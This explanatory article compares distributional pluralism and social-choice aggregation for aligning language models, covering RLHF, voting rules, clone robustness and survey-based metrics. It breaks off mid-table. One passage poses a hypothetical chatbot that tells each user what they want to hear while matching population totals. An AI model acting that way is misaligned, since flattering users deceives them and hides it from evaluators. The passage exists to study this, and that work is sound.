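# Distributional pluralism and social-choice aggregation: two ways from diverse opinions to decisions in language-model alignment

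## What it means to go from opinions to a decision

Language-model alignment means getting a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to behave as people want. Two lines of research start from the fact that people want different things. Distributional pluralism aims for a model whose answers vary in the same proportions as the views of a chosen population. Social-choice aggregation combines people's preferences using an explicit rule, an approach borrowed from the mathematical theory of voting, and developers train the model on the result.

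A prompt about economic policy gives an idea of the disagreement. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, a dataset from OpenAI, recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each of them up to 20 contested prompts. One prompt asked whether universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, would help the US economy. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible responses and then rated criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10. One criterion for the basic-income prompt was that the model should give arguments for and against, so that users could reach their own conclusion. Another was that it should go through the positives and negatives in order to come to a conclusion itself. A further criterion, that the model should take a clear, one-sided stance, got a negative rating on average (which is compatible with some people liking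 it a good deal). That leaves three possible behaviours:

- A: the model takes a side and argues for it.
- B: the model sets out both sides and leaves the conclusion to the user.
- C: the model sets out both sides and then gives its own verdict.

### From an opinion to an outcome

Someone who thinks basic income would wreck the economy may still want a chatbot to stay out of the debate and do B. The opinion that matters here is about how the model should handle the question, not about basic income itself.

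Counting many people's opinions gives a distribution, which describes how many favor each option but is not itself a decision. If half of a town's residents want a bypass and the rest want various other things, the town has not yet decided whether to build one.

A group needs a procedure to turn its members' opinions into a collective choice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a profile is the votes of all the individuals, and an aggregation rule is a function that assigns a social decision to each profile. The same people with the same opinions may reach a different decision under a different rule.

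Even then, an outcome takes effect only when the model that people use behaves differently. A committee can follow its voting rules and its chair can still ignore the result. In 2025, OpenAI collected rankings from the public to compare with its Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. The company still had to decide what to do with those rankings, and it warned that it would be less likely to adopt changes the higher they reached in its hierarchy of instructions.

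### How a language model comes to answer with probabilities

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the unfinished phrase "So long and thanks for" and a simplified vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the system produces "all the" about 34% of the time (0.44 × 0.77).

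Carrying on in this way to the end of an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the successive words of the response y:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

These probabilities, over every possible response to a prompt, make up the model's policy. Behaviour A covers a huge number of texts, all of which take a side on basic income, and the probability of A is the sum of their probabilities. If you ask the model the question a thousand times, each in a fresh conversation, the policy determines roughly how many answers will be A, B or C.

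Whoever runs the model can change these probabilities without retraining it. The system divides the model's raw scores by a setting called temperature before converting them into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words are nearly equally likely. If the system always takes the most likely word, the same prompt produces the same string every time. A model's learned probabilities can therefore be spread over many answers while its users see almost none of that variety, which matters when someone reports that a model's answers match a population's.

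The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. They then train it on instructions paired with good responses, and after that on people's preferences. The best-known method for this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes RLHF as one part of the training that now follows the web-text stage, alongside methods such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. RLHF is still the established way to bring in human preferences.

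RLHF begins with comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score r, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(annotator prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and if y's score is higher by 1, y wins about 73% of the time. Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to get scores from comparisons. If B beats A in 60% of the comparisons, B's score ends up about 0.41 higher than A's.

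The gap is the same 0.41 whether 60 annotators in 100 firmly want B and 40 firmly want A, or all 100 are wavering and each leans towards B six times in ten. The reward model therefore can't distinguish a divided public from an undecided one. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this to the method's assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicting labels are noisy readings of one common truth. The assumption does little harm on tasks where people mostly agree, but where they really disagree, fitting the scores amounts to combining their preferences, whether or not anyone intended it.

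The last step changes the policy. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the model that training started with. In the ideal case, where training reaches its optimum, the new policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(y))

where π_base is the starting policy and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C a third each, and B scores one point more than A and C, which tie. With β = 1, the trained model gives B 58% of the time. With β = 5, it gives B about 99% of the time. A gap of one point, remember, stood for annotators who preferred B to A by 73 to 27, so more than a quarter of them wanted A over B and the model now hardly ever does A. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that strong optimisation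 can magnify small differences in score.

### Two proposals from 2024

RLHF can thus reduce a good deal of disagreement to something close to a single answer. Two position papers at the same machine-learning conference in 2024 objected to this and proposed quite different remedies. Each introduces a research programme, with definitions and sketches rather than finished methods.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define a model as distributionally pluralistic with respect to a reference population if, for a given prompt, the model is as likely to provide any response as that population is. In symbols, for a population G and every response y:

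P_model(y | x) = P_G(y | x)

Distributional pluralism is defined relative to a population, so a model can be distributionally pluralistic for Japan and fail badly for Germany. Two other kinds of pluralism are Overton and steerable pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully takes on a perspective or value that somebody specifies.

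Sorensen and colleagues argue in general that AI systems should reflect human diversity, but the applications they list for distributional pluralism mostly involve modelling a population, such as simulating how groups behave or testing a survey before sending it to real people. They thought distributional pluralism was a poor fit where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and they knew of no training procedure designed to produce it. Using a matched distribution to decide how a public chatbot should behave goes beyond these applications and needs its own argument.

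*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works and still sorts the field by the same three kinds of pluralism. Twenty-nine of the works named both a kind of pluralism and a real human population to measure it against. Some addressed more than one such combination, making 38 entries, of which 18 concerned distributional pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani also replace "equal" with "approximately equal" in the definition, because researchers always estimate a population's shares from a sample.

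One objection, from *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), is that all three kinds of pluralism describe a set of responses, whereas a user sees one response at a time, in a conversation where the user may already have revealed a view. A chatbot could work out which behaviour each user would like best and supply it. Its answers across all users would then match the population's first choices exactly, yet each user would have heard only what that user wanted to hear. Because the definition compares frequencies for a fixed prompt, a careful evaluator could catch this by testing prompts that reveal the user's leanings, but not by checking only the overall totals.

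In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that RLHF already combines people's feedback implicitly, and propose doing so explicitly. In one of their sketches, several people rank the possible responses to a prompt, a stated rule merges their rankings into one, and developers train the reward model on the merged ranking. The rule is a social choice rule, a procedure that takes a profile (here, everyone's rankings) and returns a collective result. They use the idea broadly, so the result can be a full ranking of the options, a winner, a set of winners, or a lottery, which assigns a probability to each option. Lotteries suit language models rather well, since a policy already assigns probabilities to responses, and they suggest that on a controversial question fairness might count against always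 giving the same answer.

Even a vote between two options can be decided by many different rules. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people vote for one of two options, and the result is a win for either option or a tie. Two voters can produce four different profiles, and a rule can assign any of the three results to each, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible rules. With three voters there are 3⁸ = 6,561. Most of these are unreasonable, such as the rule that always elects the option with fewer votes. Social choice theorists narrow the field with axioms, which are precisely stated properties that a rule either satisfies or violates. Anonymity, for example, requires the result to stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Axioms let people see what they are accepting when they adopt a rule, though they don't make the rule right. It is hard to see this with a reward model that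 has pooled everyone's comparisons.

### Twenty-three people

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a profile of 23 voters and three options, for which three well-known voting rules produce three different rankings. Their options are abstract letters, which here stand for the three ways of handling the basic-income question. The profile is as follows.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
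|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Of 23 people, eight put A first, nine put B first and six put C first. If each person's first choice counts as their answer, a distributionally pluralistic model takes a side (A) in about 35% of its conversations, leaves the conclusion to the user (B) in about 39% and gives a balanced account with a verdict (C) in about 26%.

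Those three fractions use only one column of the table. They leave out, for example, that 11 of the 23 people like A least and that only four like C least, although C has the fewest first choices. If all nine supporters of B swapped their second and third choices, the target for a distributionally pluralistic model would not change. A social choice rule can use the whole table, though some rules also use only first choices.

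Somebody also had to write A, B and C before anyone could rank them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that pluralistic methods still define which perspectives are "in bounds", or else follow what is taken to be the distribution of public opinion. And somebody has to decide whether to put the result into the model. A model could match the 23 people's first choices exactly, or follow the result of an excellent voting rule, only because its developer happened to like the outcome. It is harder to establish whether either approach gives the 23 people power over what happens. They have that power if they could have changed the model's behaviour by giving different answers, with nobody else free to set those answers aside.

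## Choosing the decision, the people and the options

Before the 23 people in the example ranked three ways of handling one question, somebody had decided that the chatbot would discuss basic income, that these were the people to ask, and that A, B and C were the options. Any of these choices can change the result under either approach.

### Which decision people get to make

Developers make many decisions before and after they train a model on preferences. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight points at which the public could have a say, and matches most of them to problems that social choice theorists already study.

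| Decision point | What people could decide | Form of collective choice |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising a use | Whether to build a system for this purpose, and on what conditions | Voting for a small set of metrics; medians for numerical thresholds |
| Data | What mix of data to use and what to leave out | Portioning (dividing a total into shares) |
| Labels | What to do when annotators disagree about a label | Plurality or majority voting, or keeping the whole spread of labels |
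| Architecture | How to trade off capability, energy use and explainability | Voting for one of the workable designs, or vetoing unacceptable ones |
| Objectives and metrics | What training should optimise | The same as for architecture |
| Fine-tuning | Which values the model should follow | A stated rule for merging rankings; voting for a set of principles |
| Deployment | Whether the finished system meets the agreed conditions | None of its own |
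| Behaviour at runtime | Which sources and principles the live system should use | Portioning and approval votes, held in advance |

Medians suit thresholds because one extreme answer hardly moves them. If five people propose maximum error rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5%, the mean and the median are both 3%. If the last person says 50% instead, the mean rises to 12% while the median stays at 3%.

Distributional pluralism and most proposals for social-choice aggregation belong in the fine-tuning row. At that stage, people might vote on how politely an AI system should reject job applicants, but that vote does very little for someone who thinks no AI system should screen applications.

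The gap in the deployment row also matters because, as Bachmann and colleagues point out, people might agree in advance on the conditions a system must meet, yet it may not be clear whether the finished system has met them. They think this may call for another collective decision. They propose a formal test of how far a finished system responds to people's preferences, but no procedure for making that decision. When the decision is about architecture, developers can easily cite technical requirements to dismiss what the public wanted. One remedy is to let people choose only among designs that are capable enough for the task, but this gives a good deal of the power to whoever draws up the list.

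### Whose preferences count

A chatbot with users all over the world has no obvious reference population. Suppose 80 million people live in one country and 20 million in another, and the only options are A and B. In the large country 70% want B, and in the small one 20% do. If every person counts equally, B has 60% support and wins. If the two countries count equally, B has 45% and A wins. Distributional pluralism has the same problem, because the developer would still have to choose whether the model does B in 60% or 45% of its conversations.

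Conitzer and colleagues suggest that building several systems, for example one for each country, may sometimes make sense. They worry that this could divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals might conflict.

A model can match a national total and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two equally large groups and a question with two possible answers. In one group 80% choose the first answer, and in the other 20% do. A model that reverses these percentages still gives the first answer half the time overall, as the population does. They measure the error as the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for the population as a whole and 0.6 for each group. Checking smaller groups would catch this, but each group then contains fewer respondents, so the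 estimates are less reliable.

In practice, the reference population has often been the annotators. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes RLHF as alignment to the preferences of a group of annotators. It cites research from 2023 in which models trained this way shifted towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people, and reflected older and religious adults less well. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about data from crowdworkers, tech workers and university students. Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles, has the same problem. The one step the paper mentions towards letting the public write such a list included only US citizens.

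Nobody can consult everyone a global product affects, so some people have to represent the rest. Conitzer and colleagues describe several ways to choose them. A developer can draw a sample that resembles the population, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. People can also elect representatives, or delegate their say to someone they trust, who may pass it on in turn (liquid democracy). Sampling brings in people who would never stand for election, but those left out have no influence over who speaks for them. Elections give them that influence, though the views heard are then mostly those of people who run for office. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them under any of these methods.

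How big must a sample be? For a single yes-or-no question, a random sample of 1,000 people usually lands within about three percentage points of the population. Training a model is harder, because the model has to deal with a huge range of questions and the developer picks its behaviour to fit the sample. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats this as a problem in statistical learning. Each data point is one random person's view on one random issue. A candidate is a complete set of answers to all the issues, and the hope is that it agrees with the sample about as often as it agrees with the population. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two rates of agreement differ by no more than ε for every candidate, provided that the number of data points is at least

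(c / ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here c is a constant, and V measures the candidates' flexibility as the largest number of yes-or-no issues on which they between them give every possible combination of answers. Halving the permitted error takes a little over four times as much data, and a more flexible model needs more data. The result is reassuring only about the amount of data, however. The proof assumes random draws, and a million comparisons from a few hundred contractors wouldn't meet that assumption.

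Another choice is whether to count everyone's opinion equally. The anonymity axiom rules out unequal weights, because the result could change if two people with different weights swapped ballots. Conitzer and colleagues mention reasons for giving up the axiom, such as that some evaluators have more experience, or that some influence others and so don't provide independent views. Bachmann and colleagues note that a developer who ignores everyone satisfies anonymity, and add that a system may affect some people much more than others.

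Giving some people more weight can change the result under both approaches. Suppose the six people who put C first in the 23-person example are teachers whose pupils use the chatbot every day, and each teacher's choice counts twice. First choices then come to 8 for A, 9 for B and 12 for C, so C replaces B as the winner of a plurality vote, where the option with the most first choices wins. A distributionally pluralistic model would do C in 41% of its conversations, up from 26%. Bachmann and colleagues think the weights may have to differ between decision points, and that people should set them democratically, for instance through a council with expert advisers. They leave open exactly who the stakeholders are, and somebody would still have to decide who sits on the council.

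### Opinions about the world and preferences about the model

Researchers can survey the right people but ask them the wrong question. "What do you think about basic income?" and "How should the model answer questions about basic income?" can have quite different majority answers.

In a hypothetical poll of 100 people, 60 think basic income would help the economy and 40 think it wouldn't. Among the 60, 25 want a chatbot to argue their case and 35 want it to set out both sides and leave the conclusion to the user. Among the 40, 10 want it to argue their case and 30 want both sides. In total, 65 of the 100 want the chatbot to set out both sides. A developer who treated the answers about the economy as a vote on the chatbot's behaviour would build a chatbot that argues for basic income, either every time or in 60% of conversations, even though most people wanted it never to take a side.

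Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked the same people both kinds of question. They recruited 7,434 Americans and assigned each four of 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. On each issue, participants gave their own position, read one AI response and rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Some responses argued for one side. Others gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs, which is close to behaviour B. The average scores over all 20 issues were as follows.

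| Response | People on the more liberal side | People on the more conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the liberal side | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Suppose 60% of a population take the liberal side of an issue. With these scores, the liberal response averages 0.64 across the whole population (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.47) and the balanced one averages 0.69. A one-sided response would average higher than the balanced one only if more than about 78% of the population took its side.

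These are average ratings, though, not votes. People on each side rated a response that took their own side 0.06 higher than a balanced one, so if everyone voted for the kind of response they rated highest, the 60% might well get their one-sided chatbot. Balance does better on average because people rated a response that took the other side 0.21 lower than a balanced one. Choosing a voting method includes deciding whether the size of these differences should count.

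The wording of the question also matters. When participants rated fairness, balanced responses scored at most 2% lower on average than responses that took their side. For approval, the gap was just under 10%. Balanced responses were much less welcome on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and one participant objected to a balanced response about school vouchers with the words "There are not two sides of this coin".

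### Who writes the options

People can choose only from the options they are given, so whoever writes the options has what political scientists call agenda-setting power. OpenAI, for example, selected the prompts for its own public consultation. In preference training, a language model usually writes the options.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model rarely produces the religious reply, annotators rarely get to choose it, and the training data won't record that many of them would have.

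To see how often this happens, they surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts, three of which the researchers had selected to differ in values, such as traditional versus secular. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their responses fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. The researchers also sampled four responses at a time from each model, as a developer collecting preferences might. Averaged across the models, only 15% of these sets contained even one traditional response. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, but asking a model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Using this method with a single model was also better for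 teaching a model people's differing preferences than sampling from all 21.

The 41% figure itself depends on the options offered, since Meta's researchers chose both the responses and the two dimensions of value on which the responses differed. It is still hard to see how a voting rule or a matched distribution could recover a preference that nobody had the chance to express.

Letting people write the options themselves doesn't entirely solve the problem. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, distinguishes outcome pluralism, variety in what a system produces, from procedural pluralism, in which the people affected also have authority over categories, evidence and rules. In one of Mushkani's cases, a project on generating images of public spaces, participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. The project then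 used majority voting to turn people's judgements into preferences between pairs of images. The resulting model did better than the original, but people often gave neutral answers. Mushkani suggests that some of these answers may have meant that the image didn't show enough to judge, or that people disagreed in a way that shouldn't be reduced to a choice between two images.

### Listing the same option twice

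Listing near-identical options separately can also distort a vote. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a group is choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant, and 52% prefer the Chinese one. Someone then argues that the Chinese restaurant's two floors should be separate options. Nobody cares much about the floor, but 26% put one floor first and 26% the other. The Indian restaurant now wins a plurality vote with 48%, although most of the group still prefers the Chinese one.

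Social choice theorists call two options clones if no voter ranks another option between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding a clone of an option never changes whether the winner is one of the clones or, if it isn't, which option wins.

Few restaurants have clones, but chatbot responses have plenty. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model tends to concentrate its probability on a few kinds of answer, each of which it can express in countless ways by changing the wording, the order or the length. How many versions of an answer end up in the data depends largely on how developers sampled and filtered them. Using several models may not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that two models from the Qwen family, asked for a motto for a self-help page, gave the same one word for word. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence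 for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of that paper's evidence, but when they collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5% of them compared it to a river. (Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this is an extreme case.)

Adding copies of a response can change the ranking that standard reward learning produces. With enough data and a separate score for every response, a reward model ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, and the copies change which alternatives are likely to be drawn.

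In the 23-person example, C wins 25 of its 46 comparisons with A and B, or 54%, while B wins 24 of 46, or 52%, so C gets the highest score. Adding C′, a reworded version of C that people like as much as the original, gives B the highest score even though nobody's opinion has changed. B beats C by 13 to 10, so it beats C′ by the same margin, and its record improves to 37 out of 69, or 53.6%. C ties with C′ and falls to 36.5 out of 69, or 52.9%.

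Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, ask for robustness to approximate clones, meaning that a new response similar enough to an existing one should get nearly the same score and hardly change the scores of all the old responses. They prove that the standard method fails this requirement. They also trained reward models on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions centred on romance got the highest average score with the original data, but those centred on art did when near-copies were added. This is a single constructed case, and Procaccia and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common the problem is in practice.

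Their remedy is to give each response a weight w that reflects how unusual it is. Training then looks for the scores r that minimise

− Σ w(y) × w(y′) × P(y beats y′) × log Q(y beats y′)

plus a small penalty that keeps the scores from growing too large. The sum runs over pairs of responses, P is the share of annotators who prefer y, and Q is the share that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the scores. Apart from the weights and the penalty, this is the ordinary way to fit a reward model.

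To find the weights, they convert each response into a point in space using an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of a text. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. For example, if three responses are at three corners of a square, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a fourth response is added right beside the third, those two have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two drop to 0.34 and 0.24. In the 23-person example, if C and C′ each count for half, C returns to first place.

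The guarantee depends on what counts as similar. As Halpern and colleagues note, it holds only for a particular embedding, distance measure and space of possible responses, and somebody has to choose all three. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity of pairs of responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* had used as a sign of convergence. Behaviour C differs from B only in its verdict, which might be one sentence in thirty, so an embedding could easily place them close together. The remedy would then treat them as near-copies, even though the 23 people split 13 to 10 between them.

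Switching to a different rule may not solve the problem either. A maximal lottery is a lottery over options that no other lottery beats in expected majority margin. Exact clones don't affect it, but Halpern and colleagues point out that an approximate clone can change it, however close the copy is.

### Duplicates and distribution matching

Distribution matching handles duplicates better, at least in theory. Before the split, a model that matches the diners' first choices picks the Chinese restaurant 52% of the time. After the split, it picks each of the restaurant's two floors 26% of the time, for the same total. This assumes that the people who chose the restaurant divide themselves between the floors and nobody else changes their answer. If a tenth of respondents click at random, the restaurant gets half of those clicks when it is one of two options, and two thirds when it is two of three.

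Sharpening the distribution brings the problem back. If the system always gives the most common answer, it picks the Indian restaurant. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the Indian restaurant's share from 48% to 63%. Without the split, the same setting would have lowered its share to 46%.

Duplicates can also mislead an evaluator. A model that always chose the ground floor when it chose Chinese would have a total variation distance of 0.26 from the diners, a large error that none of them would care about. Counting the two floors as one option before measuring the distance fixes this.

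Few free-text answers are identical, so someone has to merge them in that way before there are any shares to match. This takes the same judgement about similarity as the weighting remedy. If the evaluator groups B and C together as "balanced", the target for the 23 people becomes 35% A and 65% balanced. A model that never gave a verdict could then match this target perfectly, even though six of the 23 put C first.

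## Matching a model's answers to the distribution of opinion

In distribution matching, a developer first decides whom to ask, what to ask about and which options to offer. The developer then measures the gap between the share of the population that chose each option and how often the model gives it. The last step is to train or prompt the model to close that gap, preferably also on questions and for groups that the training data didn't cover.

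Most research on this uses ordinary opinion surveys, because pollsters have already asked large samples of people thousands of questions. Good results on these surveys show the technique can work, but a developer who wanted to match people's preferences between behaviours A, B and C would first need much more data of the kind CoVal collected.

### From survey answers to a target

To build a target, researchers code each respondent's answer as a probability of 1 on the chosen option and 0 on the rest. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of public opinion in Asia, averages these answers using the survey's demographic weights, which correct for differences between the respondents and the population. Suppose half the respondents are over 50 but only 40% of the population is, and an option appeals to 60% of older people and 30% of younger people. Weighting lowers the option's share from 45% to 42%.

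Studies often take their questions from OpinionQA or GlobalOpinionQA. OpinionQA, from 2023, has 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), though some later studies use only 100 to 500 of them. GlobalOpinionQA draws on the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 2,088 questions and 131 countries. Not every country answered every question, so this version has 28,763 country-question pairs, each with its own target.

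### Reading the model's distribution

A researcher can measure a model's distribution of answers by labelling the options A, B and C and reading the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token. The researcher can also ask the question many times and count the answers, or ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option.

Token probabilities are quick to get, but they change with the order and labels of the options. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by leaving the options out. The model answered in its own words, as if in an interview, and a second language model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. The sorting also introduces error. Its agreement with an expert's sorting, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

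More worryingly, the readings can contradict one another. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three models to predict how people in 66 countries and regions had answered the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. The stated percentages were closer to the human distributions overall, mainly because they matched the spread of answers better. They were hardly better at picking the most popular answer. Entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are distributed, averaged 0.77 for people, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for the token probabilities. The stated percentages therefore slightly overstated how divided people were, while the token probabilities greatly understated it.

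In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin comes up heads 0.5% of the time and asked it to flip the coin. The model assigned heads a probability of 68%. It could correctly identify most of the distributions it could not sample from, and larger models were no better at sampling.

Stated percentages are not always the most accurate, though. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, had GPT-3.5 judge whether texts were offensive or abusive and compared its judgements with those of human annotators. On tweets about Brexit, the stated percentages had a total variation distance of 0.36 from the annotators' judgements, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for repeated sampling and token probabilities. The annotators agreed unanimously on 69% of the full set of tweets, and the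 stated percentages went wrong mainly on these. Percentages that exaggerate disagreement match opinion well on divisive survey questions but badly on questions where people agree.

Distributional pluralism concerns the answers a model gives, so an accurate list of percentages shows that the model can predict a survey, not that it has the property. Liu and colleagues suggest a weighted average of the token probabilities and the stated percentages. This average agrees with the model's most likely answer 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for the stated percentages alone, with a small loss of accuracy. But it is only a new way to describe the model and doesn't change how the model answers.

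### Measuring the gap

In the 23-person example, the target is 8/23 for A, 9/23 for B and 6/23 for C. Suppose a model does A in 5% of its conversations, B in 90% and C in 5%. The total variation distance is

½ × (|0.348 − 0.05| + |0.391 − 0.90| + |0.261 − 0.05|) ≈ 0.51

This means the model would have to change 51 of every 100 answers to match the target, 30 from B to A and 21 from B to C. The scale runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common.

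Many papers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. It compares each distribution with M, the average of the two, which here is 20% A, 65% B and 16% C (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/M(y)) + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂(Q(y)/M(y))

For the 23 people (P) the sum is 0.19, for the model (Q) it is 0.25, and the average is about 0.22 bits. To see what that means, imagine tossing a fair coin to decide whether to draw an answer from the people or from the model. Seeing the answer gives you 0.22 bits of information, on average, about how the coin landed. One full bit would settle the matter, and zero would leave you guessing. (If you guessed "model" whenever you saw B and "people" otherwise, you'd be right about 75% of the time.)

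The square root of the divergence, about 0.47, is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Unlike with the divergence, going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Here, a divergence of 0.22 and a distance of 0.47 describe the same gap. The two measures have similar names and abbreviations, so it helps to check which one a paper reports.

Neither measure accounts for the order of the options. That is fine for unordered options, but not for a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Suppose everyone answers "somewhat likely", the second of four options. A model that always answers "very likely" and one that always answers "very unlikely" both have a total variation distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance also reflects how far answers have to move along the scale, so it is 1 for the first model and 2 for the second. Surveys include both kinds of question.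 *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the two types of measure, while Wu and colleagues also report a version in which the measure depends on the type of question.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that chose A, B or C with equal probability would be only 0.07 from the 23 people in total variation distance, because they are almost evenly split. Liu and colleagues found the same effect at the scale of a country. Mongolia ranked second of 66 countries and regions in how closely it matched one model's stated percentages, although the model was trained on virtually no Mongolian text. Both Mongolian opinion and the model's percentages were close to evenly spread.

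Even a perfect model won't score zero if researchers estimate its distribution from a limited number of answers. For the 23 people, its measured distance would average about 0.18 after 10 answers and 0.06 after 100. The survey has sampling error too. The best papers therefore report how far apart two samples of people are and how well a uniform guess does, and show where the model falls between the two.

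### Evidence that alignment narrows the range of answers

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues hypothesized that standard alignment training makes models less distributionally pluralistic. Predicting the next word of web text rewards a model for reproducing how often people write different things, and the later stages of training don't. They compared several models before and after alignment on GlobalOpinionQA and on a 120-question personality test. Most aligned models were further from the human distributions. The Jensen–Shannon distance between Gemma 7B's answers and Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. For GPT-3 it rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, and on the personality test GPT-3 got closer to the human distribution, though they couldn't confirm that the two versions of GPT-3 were a proper before-and-after pair.

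Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, interpreted the narrowing more favourably. They put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to Llama 2 before and after alignment, drew five answers to each, and had GPT-4 classify every answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". After alignment, the model mostly gave both sides instead of taking one. Its answers were about eleven times as long, and the five answers to each question were much more alike. On a second set of open-ended questions, the content that the aligned model left out tended to be unhelpful.

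In the running example, this moves the model from A towards B. That takes it further from people's own views on basic income, but may well bring it closer to how they want a chatbot to handle the question.

Grief-Albert and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models, with three pairs of a base model and its post-trained version (the one that has also gone through instruction and preference training). The test was 59 questions about the economy from a Pew survey, for Americans overall and for six groups such as Republicans and Protestants. These are the average total variation distances, where lower is better:

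| Model | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, post-trained | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

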